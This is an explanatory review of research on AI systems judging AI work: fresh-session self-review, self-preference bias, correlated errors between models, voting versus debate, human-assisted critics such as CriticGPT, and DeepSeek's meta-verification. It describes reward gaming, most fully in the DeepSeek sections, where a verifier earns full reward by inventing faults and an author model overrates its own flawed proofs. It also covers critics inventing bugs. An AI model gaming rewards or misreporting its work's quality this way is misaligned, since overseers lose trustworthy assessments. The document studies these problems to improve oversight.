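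A simpler remedy is to review the work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* proposed this so that the model would treat its own work as someone else's. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reanalyzed the data after excluding one run with doubtful records. Review in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the original session, a difference that could be due to chance. F1 combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reports that match a planted error. So designers who give each role its own session may gain little from the new session itself.

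### How to measure a judge's bias toward its own work

A single judge is usually a different model from the author, partly to avoid *self-preference*, a model's tendency to overrate its own work. Song cites a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng as evidence that language models favor their own output. Measuring this bias requires ruling out other reasons a model might give its own answers high marks. The answers may really be better, the model may accept nearly everything, or its errors may be ones that would fool any judge.

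Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, controlled for all of these possibilities. They had six small vision-language models answer questions about medical images, and kept only the wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a new session and without being told which model had written them. Because every answer was wrong, every acceptance was a mistake. The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for how lenient each judge was in general and how convincing each answering model's errors were.

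All six models still favored their own errors. The odds of accepting a wrong answer (the ratio of acceptances to rejections) were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 60% of the wrong answers it didn't write would accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

The judges showed self-preference even though they did not know whose answers they were reading. Jin and colleagues also asked the models to solve the problems again without seeing the wrong answers. In 79% of cases, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it. The judge accepts the wrong answer because it misreads the image in the same way it did when it wrote that answer, so hiding the author's identity does not prevent the mistake.

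Breaking the review into smaller steps did help. In Jin and colleagues' method, the model first identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival one. A new session then looks for that detail without knowing either answer, and another session decides which answer the observation supports. This lowered false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged independently of the proposed answer. Every step used the same model, so the gain did not come from a different reviewer. This is some of the best evidence that dividing up a review can help by itself, although the method separates observation from interpretation rather than a critic from an adjudicator.

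### Lenient judges and missing evidence

Without this method, the six models accepted 71% of all wrong answers when they judged their own work. False acceptance was more common than false rejection in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Tanveer's self-reviewer erred in the opposite direction, so leniency varies with the model and the task, and probably with the prompt. Anyone who relies on an AI judge therefore has to measure its errors on the kind of work it will review.

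Judges also respond to features unrelated to correctness. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025), a review of the field, reports that they tend to favor longer answers and phrasing that resembles their own. Song also mentions position bias, in which a judge comparing two answers favors one because of where it appears. Experimenters can detect it by swapping the order. Position bias is a bigger problem for rankings than for pass-or-fail review of a single piece of work, where there is no order to influence the judge.

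Some errors occur because the judge lacks information. As You and colleagues point out, a judge reading a report of an AI agent's actions may not know what files the agent left behind or whether its program runs. Adding a critic that reads the same report would not help. In an experiment on AI-written software described by Yu, a judge that could inspect the intermediate work disagreed with the majority of human evaluators 0.3% of the time, compared with 31% for a judge that saw only the final output.

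### What a second opinion is worth

Choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models and ten options for most questions, two models that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

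A second opinion catches fewer errors when the judge and the author tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge works out its own answer to each question and accepts the author's if the two match. On 100 questions that the author got wrong, each with three wrong options, the judge also gets half wrong. If their wrong answers match only by chance, the judge accepts about 17 of the author's 100 wrong answers. If they match 60% of the time, it accepts 30. The judge still catches most of the errors, but it misses nearly twice as many as it would if the mistakes were independent.

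Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the similarity among accurate models, because two models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing an error when the key is wrong. But if the pattern is real, the two best models on the market are less independent as author and judge than you would assume from their different names.

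The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to proofs or programs, which can go wrong in far more than three ways. Two models can still share the assumption behind an error, such as the belief that all the cuts in a rectangle run from side to side. Lu and colleagues measured the similarity between models' solutions and found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

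Song tested second opinions on longer work by planting 150 errors in 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing itself. The evidence is also weaker because Song has no raw output for the Claude reviews, only records that another AI session transcribed.

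Song's result concerns finding faults, where combining two reviewers means pooling their lists. The pooled list contains both reviewers' false alarms along with the real faults they found, so somebody still has to decide which items are real. A vote avoids that work by counting verdicts.

### When most voters share the mistake

Majority voting works well only when models tend to make different errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave a multiple-choice legal test to a range of models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The paper concludes that the group's responses include the right answers, but that no rule for combining the responses can recover those answers without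 the answer key.

The 98.4% is an inflated measure of what the group knows, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. Still, a majority vote certainly discards some knowledge, because it ignores the reasons that would distinguish a lone expert from a lone guesser.

### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

One way to use those reasons is to let the voters read one another's answers. In a method that Du and colleagues proposed in 2023, several AI agents, often copies of one model, answer a question separately. Each agent then reads the others' answers and may revise its own. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the final one. Researchers call this *multi-agent debate*, but it has no adjudicator, and no agent has the job of finding faults.

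The method beat a single answer in its early tests, but it used many more model calls. Huang and colleagues repeated it on about 1,300 grade-school math problems with three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of discussion, which took nine responses per problem. It scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single response and 88.2% for a plain vote among nine separate responses.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of voting by comparing votes taken before and after discussion. It used five agents and seven benchmarks. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of discussion 73.8% and a vote without discussion 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. More discussion did not help, and when every Qwen agent could read all the others' responses, the average fell from 73.8% after two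 rounds to 70.5% after five.

Voting's advantage was smaller than the averages suggest. For Qwen, the vote's whole lead comes from a set of arithmetic problems, on which it scored 99% and the best form of discussion scored 84%. Without that set, both average about 73%. Discussion did slightly better on questions about medicine and everyday knowledge. For Llama, the vote keeps a lead of about two points without the arithmetic. Overall, discussion rarely beat a vote by much, sometimes did far worse, and used more computation.

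In one form of discussion, a central agent combined the other agents' responses. This form comes closest to having an adjudicator, and it did worst of all. With Qwen it averaged at most 66.7%, less than a single agent working alone. The central agent received competing answers rather than specific objections, so the result is weak evidence about a critic followed by an adjudicator. But it does show that a decision-maker at the end of a process can make the outcome worse.

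### Why beliefs may not improve on average

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. When it sees another agent's answer, it adds one to the weight of that answer. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so that it picks the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents that are also right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five are right, so its weights become 9 and 6 and it is still right 60% of the time.

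The general case works the same way. Let $S$ be the agent's total weight and $p$ the share of it on the right answer. If the agent reads $n$ answers from agents whose average chance of being right is also $p$, its expected new share is

$$\frac{pS + np}{S+n} = p.$$

The share may rise or fall in any one discussion, depending on which answers the other agents give, but its expected value stays the same. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *martingale*. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy was also roughly flat from round to round.

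A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time and there are two possible answers, the majority is right 68% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that this probability approaches certainty as the number of agents grows, as long as each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other. Discussion can weaken this effect. If the agents copy one another, their average accuracy stays the same but their votes become less independent, and if all five adopt one agent's answer, the majority is no more likely to be right than that agent.

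The proof depends on agents treating every answer alike. In the model, an answer adds one to its own weight whether it is right with a clear derivation or wrong with a bad one. If agents gave more weight to good arguments, the average belief would drift toward the truth and the equation would no longer hold. The theorem therefore leaves room for gains from argument, but it shows that exchanging answers brings no gain on average unless someone can tell good reasons from bad ones.

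Choi and colleagues tested this by using the answer key to make any agent that reached the right answer keep it. After five rounds, the Qwen agents scored 68% on formal logic instead of 50%. Nobody has an answer key in practice, so they tried using the majority's answer instead, for example by letting agents keep an answer that matched it. That improved the discussion, but its average score was still slightly below the plain vote's. A separate adjudicator could also replace the answer key, and its value would depend on how often it recognizes a sound objection.

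### Juries that must agree

When passing bad work is the more serious error, a review can require every judge to approve. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested such juries on AI-written SQL database queries. They gave 82 tasks to 15 open models and ran each query on ten databases to check whether its results matched those of a human-written query. The six best models then judged the 492 queries they had written, including their own. The researchers tested every possible jury of one to six members.

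Single judges differed widely. Some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best judges classified just under 70% correctly when right and wrong queries counted equally. The best juries of two or three still accepted nearly all the correct queries and accepted somewhat below 60% of the wrong ones, a small improvement. If judges who each accept 60% of wrong queries made independent mistakes, two would both accept only 36%, and three would all accept 22%. The juries probably fell short of this because their judges tended to miss the same errors.

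Juries of four or five had low false acceptance rates, but they also rejected more correct queries. These rates are approximate and based on fairly few wrong queries, because five of the six models had solved almost every task. The choice of judges mattered as well as their number. CodeLlama-34B did no better than chance at telling its own right queries from its wrong ones, while the best single judge, gpt-oss-120b, separated right from wrong well. The strongest models were also good judges of their own queries, so a rule against self-review would have excluded some good judges.

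When a jury must be unanimous, any judge can veto a query without anyone checking the reason. A sound query therefore fails if one judge imagines a fault in it. Validating the alleged fault first, as Nie and colleagues do with proofs, could prevent this, provided the validating model doesn't make the same mistake.

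## AI critics with a human making the decision

Two models that share a mistake cannot correct each other, so a natural remedy is to have a person judge the critic's report. AI companies train models partly on human ratings of the models' answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and raters who miss a fault end up rewarding it. OpenAI therefore trained AI critics to help raters, reasoning that a person can check an alleged fault more easily than find one.

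### Critics for summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), evaluators read a text and a short summary of one aspect of it, then listed every fault they could find in the summary. Some also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore, and these evaluators listed about 50% more faults. Most of the additional faults were minor, but some were serious. The study used models of the GPT-3 generation, so its numbers are out of date.

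To test whether a longer list just meant that people were accepting bad objections, the researchers asked some writers to hide a fault in a misleading summary, then had the same writers check what the evaluators reported. Evaluators found the hidden fault 27% of the time on their own and 45% with the critic's help. The writers considered 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones. The proportion of bad objections therefore barely changed, but their number rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary because people made more objections overall. That increase would matter under a rule that fails work for a single confirmed fault.

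Evaluators with help also rated the model's summaries lower than unaided evaluators did, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Without an independent standard for summary quality, nobody can tell which ratings were more accurate.

### Faults a model can detect but not explain

A critic can only help an adjudicator if it can put the fault into words. Saunders and colleagues measured how often models fail to do this by comparing three abilities on the same scale:

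- *Generation* is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- *Discrimination* is the quality of the answer the model picks when it writes two and keeps the one it considers less likely to be faulty.
- *Critique* is the quality of the answer that survives when the model writes a critique of each and a person keeps the one with the less serious valid fault.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Picking one of two answers at random gives a right one 50% of the time, and picking perfectly gives one 75% of the time, because both answers are wrong in a quarter of the pairs. If picking by the model's own verdicts gives a right answer 65% of the time and picking by its critiques gives one 60% of the time, the gap suggests that the model detects some faults it doesn't explain.

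On summaries, choosing answers by the models' verdicts gave better results than choosing by their critiques, and the gap was no smaller in larger models. Verdicts also did better on SAT problems, but critiques did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions. Critiques have one advantage in this comparison because someone else discards the invalid ones, so the model can raise faults it is unsure about. Verdicts have a different advantage because a model might recognize a careless writer's style and mark the answer down without noticing any particular fault.

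A drawback of separating fault-finding from the final decision is that a human who relies on the critic's report never learns of suspicions the critic cannot explain. A single judge doing both jobs could act on them.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a model from the GPT-4 family and is also now outdated. To train it, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, describe each bug and rank several critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT then learned to write critiques that people would rank highly.

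In one example, a program was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the check, which is a real security hole. The same critique complained that the program opened files only for reading, which is not really a fault because nobody had asked for anything else. A human reviewer has to keep the first complaint and delete the second.

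CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted for a critique both caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. But both models invented faults and raised trivial complaints more often than people did.

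The researchers then gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft. The contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they mostly checked CriticGPT's work. Their edited critiques covered more of the serious problems than critiques by people working alone, and about as many as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented faults than CriticGPT's critiques but more than those of people working alone.

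A more cautious critic would also invent fewer faults, so the human's contribution could have been no more than extra strictness about what to report. McAleese and colleagues could check this because they had a way to adjust CriticGPT's caution. It generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and kept the one with the highest score,

$$s = r + \lambda h,$$

where $r$ is a prediction of how highly people would rate the critique, $h$ is the number of passages it criticizes and $\lambda$ sets how much the score rewards length. Raising $\lambda$ uncovers more real bugs and produces more spurious ones. The contractors working with CriticGPT achieved a better combination of the two than CriticGPT did at any setting, which means they were telling real faults from invented ones. They didn't always succeed. In its announcement, OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the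 company acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing an invented fault.

Human judgments of individual criticisms have since become a way to evaluate AI critics. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged whether each criticism in reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals was correct, significant and supported by evidence. Comparing overall scores would not be enough, because two reviews can give a paper the same score while objecting to entirely different things.

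### Do people decide better with a critic?

Finding more faults does not guarantee a better decision. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference overstates how much a critique helps its reader, because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

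An experiment in the paper's appendix measured decisions directly. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem, without running any code. One solution passed all its tests and the other failed. Critiques of both solutions from an early version of the critic did not significantly help. The researchers had generated many solutions to find wrong ones that looked convincing, but they generated only one critique per solution, and the critic couldn't find the bugs.

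Even a good report can make the decision worse if the person reading it defers to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%, so letting people decide every case would have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

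Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the people deciding these cases could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had gathered. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence as well led them to rely on the AI too much. This supports giving an adjudicator the critic's evidence but not its conclusion, at least when the adjudicator is a person. The benefit may not last, because the evidence stopped helping once people had gained practice at the task.

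### People judging a debate

Debate gives the adjudicator an argument for each side, so a person inclined to defer to an AI has to choose which argument to believe. Earlier debate experiments had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) added a measure of each adjudicator's beliefs before the debate, which separates its effect from what people already knew.

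The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, each with one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn. People recruited online chose the statement they believed, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read one debate and then chose again. The researchers told them not to look anything up. The five human experiments, which included variations on this procedure, produced 507 decisions.

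One pair of statements concerned US policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government funded research into such flights and lost interest after concluding they weren't viable. The debater defending the truth pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, entered commercial service in 1976. The opposing debater argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A participant who had never heard of Concorde learned a decisive fact, so part of any gain from these debates comes from the facts debaters supply rather than from hearing opposing arguments.

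Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. The *p*-value, the probability of a change at least this large if debate had no effect, was .028. With consultancy, in which participants could question a single copy of Claude, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

The table gives the number of people who changed their minds in each direction, which the percentages don't show. It also gives these counts for two AI models that judged the same debates.

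| Adjudicator and procedure | Right before | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 38 of 92 (41%) | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 | 53 of 92 (58%) |
| People, consultancy | 41 of 80 (51%) | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 | 39 of 80 (49%) |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 168 of 198 (85%) | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 | 179 of 198 (90%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 162 of 190 (85%) | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 | 150 of 190 (79%) |

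The people who judged debates changed 35% of their wrong answers but only 11% of their right ones. They had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy would have tended to rise even if some of them had just guessed again. But guessing again would have changed right and wrong answers at the same rate, so people were responding to something in the arguments. With consultancy, people changed 41% of their wrong answers and 44% of their right ones.

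That result for consultancy is close to what its design would produce, because the researchers assigned the consultant the false statement as often as the true one. A consultant free to defend its own answer would probably have done much better, since Claude Opus 4.5 likely knew many of these facts. The comparison is evidence that an opponent protects people from an AI arguing for a falsehood, but it leaves open whether a debate is better than asking the same AI for its honest opinion.

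### How much depends on the starting point

If a share $p$ of adjudicators start out right, and a debate changes a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, the share who end up right is

$$p' = p(1-a) + (1-p)b.$$

Debate raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy $p$ is less than $b/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the share of right answers that people abandon and $b$ is the share of wrong answers that they correct. With the human rates of 11% and 35%, the threshold is about 77%. A group that started at 85% and changed its answers at those rates would fall to about 81%. This is not a forecast, because better-informed people would probably give up fewer right answers. But the gain of 16 percentage points was measured in people who knew little about the subject, and it may not carry over to people who know more.

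Carro and colleagues deliberately chose topics unfamiliar to participants because debate is meant for questions beyond the adjudicator's expertise. They also balanced the sample so that about half the participants began with the right general belief about the topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, randomly removing responses from the larger group where necessary. This let them observe people being misled as well as corrected, but it also means that the accuracy figures don't describe the general public, let alone expert reviewers.

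The questions were also simple. Each depended on a fact, whereas a reviewer of a proof or a large program has to follow many steps that build on one another. The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject experts verified them.

### When weaker models judge the same debates

Without debate, GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 84.85% of the time, far more often than people did after reading a debate. Debate raised its accuracy to 90.40% (*p* = .044). Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same level, 85.26%, and fell to 78.95%, but that fall narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = .068) and is suggestive at most. Starting accuracy therefore can't fully explain the models' results. GPT-5.2 kept almost all of its right answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave them up about as often as people did and corrected fewer of its wrong ones.

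None of the other three proprietary models changed significantly. All three small open models lost accuracy, but only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. The small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% of the time when it came second. Testing only one order could have made debate look either helpful or very harmful for this model. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't show this order effect.

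These results are hard to interpret because the models had probably seen many of the facts in training. They could learn little from a debate, which also exposed them to a skilled argument for something false. Their situation was therefore quite different from that of an adjudicator facing work it can't evaluate alone.

The researchers tried to make the models ignorant by instructing each one to hold a true or false general belief about the topic, which lowered initial accuracy to about 50%. After the debate, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but hardly changed for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. However, the researchers had told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that kept a false belief may have judged badly or may have been following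 its assigned role. Elasky and colleagues tested AI adjudicators without assigned beliefs and found a clearer condition for when a critic helps, based on how well the critic itself can judge answers.

### Panels of people and panels of models

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several adjudicators decide better than one. After the fact, they put human participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a difference of two groups in each case. The gains from before to after the debate were significant under both voting methods, but they include the effect of the debate itself. Individuals were right 54% to 63% of the time after reading a debate, depending on the experiment, so voting added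 only a few points.

More confident people were still right more often. After a debate, participants were right 61.3% of the time overall, but those who reported a confidence of at least 75 were right 74.0% of the time. In the experiment where small groups discussed the debate before giving a final answer, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, though confidence rose.

The AI panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave some copies the true general belief and others the false one, and either side could have a majority of one. Using seven copies instead of three did not significantly improve any method of reaching a decision. After the debate, a vote among three was right 53.8% of the time and a vote among seven 56.3%. With confidence weighting, the figures were 55.3% and 62.1%, but the larger panels had already scored 63.1% before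 the debate. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy because the copies were more confident in answers that fitted their assigned belief, whether or not those answers were right.

During discussion, the copies tended to adopt the majority's answer. In panels of three, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. Minority judges who held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those who held the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, these two rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. The tendency to follow the majority is well supported, but the evidence that wrong views were more persuasive than right ones is weaker, because the difference in the panels of three could be due to chance.

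Requiring agreement lowered accuracy. When the majority of a three-member panel began with the true belief, a vote after the debate would have been right 92.6% of the time, but panels required to agree reached the right decision only 81.9% of the time. Panels that failed to agree counted as wrong, which may explain part of the difference.

Mixed panels did better in discussion. With seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges who held the correct belief were less likely to abandon it. However, variety may not be the only reason, because the mixed panels also included models that knew more of the answers than Claude Sonnet 4 did, and every judge had an invented demographic profile.

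## Training a second model to check the first checker's complaints

OpenAI's contractors could throw out many of CriticGPT's invented bugs, but training a model to write proofs takes far more judgments than people can supply. Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek addressed this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) by training one model to review proofs and a second to check whether the first model's complaints were true.

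### How an invented fault can earn full marks

DeepSeek's *verifier* is a single model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and then scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap gets 0.

To train it, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a high reward. The reward depended on how close the verifier's score $s'$ came to the expert's score $s$:

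$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

A second factor, worth 1 or 0, enforced the required layout.

Suppose the verifier reads the ant proof, which deserves a 0 because it falsely claims that the small rectangles form strips. One analysis refutes the claim with a counterexample of three rectangles, gives the proof a 0 and earns the full reward of 1. A second misses the false claim and objects instead that the ant might leave the large rectangle, which is impossible. It also gives the proof a 0, so it also earns 1. A third finds the false claim but calls it a minor error and gives the proof 0.5, so it earns only 0.5, half the reward of the analysis that invented a problem.

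The verifier is penalized for inventing a fault in a sound proof, because doing so lowers the score below 1. The loophole exists only for flawed proofs, where the verifier can guess the verdict from a general impression and then give any reason for it.

### Rewarding real faults

Shao and colleagues call their remedy *meta-verification*. Mathematicians rated the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those ratings. It checks whether the proof contains what the analysis attributes to it, whether each alleged fault is real, and whether the faults justify the score. An analysis gets 0 if all its alleged faults are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. The verifier's new reward is

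$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. For the ant proof, this gives the following rewards, assuming a correct layout and an accurate meta-verifier.

| Faults the analysis reports | Score given | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strip claim is false | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
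| The ant might leave the large rectangle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An analysis that reports no faults still gets the top rating from the meta-verifier. The meta-verifier is instructed to judge only the faults an analysis reports, even if it missed obvious errors in the proof, so only the score term penalizes missed faults.

These rules also discourage the verifier from listing every fault. Once it has reported one fatal fault, a second complaint cannot raise its reward but can lower it. If the second complaint has probability $q$ of being real, reporting it reduces the expected rating from 1 to $(1+q)/2$. The safest policy is to report one certain fault and stop. That is enough to fail a proof, but an author who wants to repair it needs the whole list. Nie and colleagues, by contrast, instruct their critic to report doubtful steps.

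On proofs held back from training, meta-verification raised the average rating of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 but left its accuracy in predicting the experts' scores unchanged. The way the reward is calculated may explain this difference. The meta-verifier's rating affects the reward only when the verifier's score has already earned some of it, so the rating mostly selects among analyses whose verdicts are right or nearly right.

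The ratings may overstate the improvement in the verifier's reasons, because they came from the meta-verifier itself. The verifier had been trained to score well with that model, so part of the rise could come from learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. A score of 0.85 also doesn't mean that the verifier had invented 15% of its faults, since an analysis that reports no faults normally gets a 1 and one that mixes real and invented faults gets 0.5.

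### Labelling new proofs without experts

As DeepSeek's author model improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed to train on these harder cases. Shao and colleagues automated the scoring of new proofs in three steps:

1. The verifier writes $n$ separate analyses of the proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault $m$ times. The analysis stands if a majority of the checks confirm it.
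3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a fault that survives checking, the proof gets a 1. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

With $n = 4$, $m = 3$ and $k = 2$, suppose two analyses of the ant proof report the false strip claim and give a 0, one reports that the ant might leave the rectangle and also gives a 0, and one gives a 1. All three checks confirm the first analysis, two of three confirm the second, and none confirms the third. The first two analyses count as valid and both give the lowest score, so the proof gets a 0. If only one analysis had found the strip claim, the proof would have gone to an expert or been dropped from the training data.

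This procedure can catch faults that a majority vote would miss. Suppose each analysis has a 30% chance of identifying the false claim, independently of the others, and the checks are always right. With eight analyses and $k = 2$, the proof gets the right label 74% of the time. In 20% of cases, only one analysis identifies the fault, so the proof is left unlabelled. In the remaining 6%, none does, and the proof wrongly gets a 1. A majority vote among the same eight analyses would reject the proof only 6% of the time, because at least five of them would have to identify the fault.

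Eight analyses by one model are unlikely to be fully independent. If the verifier tends to overlook a certain kind of fault, all eight may miss it, and the next verifier will then train on a flawed proof labelled as perfect. The procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no agreement rate.

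### Back to one model

DeepSeek used the verifier's scores as rewards to train the author. When the researchers asked the author to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They could have left all reviewing to the verifier. Instead, they trained the author to review itself as strictly as the verifier would. For a response with the right layout, the reward was

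$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how closely the author's own score matches the verifier's, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the faults the author reports in its own work.

An author that writes a worthless proof earns a reward of 0 if it calls the proof perfect and 0.24 if it admits the real faults. A proof that deserves a score of 0.5 earns 0.50 if the author calls it perfect and 0.62 if the author assesses it honestly. Only a correct proof that the author recognizes as correct earns 1, so the author does best by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it answers.

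Training also combined the roles within individual models. The researchers trained the verifier to do meta-verification, started each proof-writing model from a trained verifier, and started later verifiers from a model that could both write and verify proofs. For their hardest tests, they used only the final proof-writing model, which both wrote and reviewed the proofs.

In those tests, the model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 reviews of each proof. It then used the reviews, favoring those that reported faults, to revise the highest-scoring proofs for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 reviews. Even if each review had only a 1% chance of wrongly failing a sound proof, independently of the rest, only 53% of sound proofs would pass all 64. The search had no separate validation step, unlike the system in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*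 (2026), which confirms a flaw before rejecting a proof.

Human experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit on a fifth, both gold-medal performances. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results show that a model can review its own work well enough to be useful after the right training. However, the researchers did not run the same search without meta-verification, so it is unclear how much that step contributed.

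### Do better reasons bring better verdicts?

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025), a paper from the company Superficial Labs that uses DeepSeek's reward formula, reports the most dramatic figures for meta-verification: verifiers invent issues 19% of the time without it and 4% with it. The claim is best treated as unsupported, because the paper gives no sample size or counting method for these numbers and does not say which test they come from. Even if the drop is real, it might come from filtering and not from better training, since the paper also describes using meta-verification to delete unconfirmed issues from a finished report.

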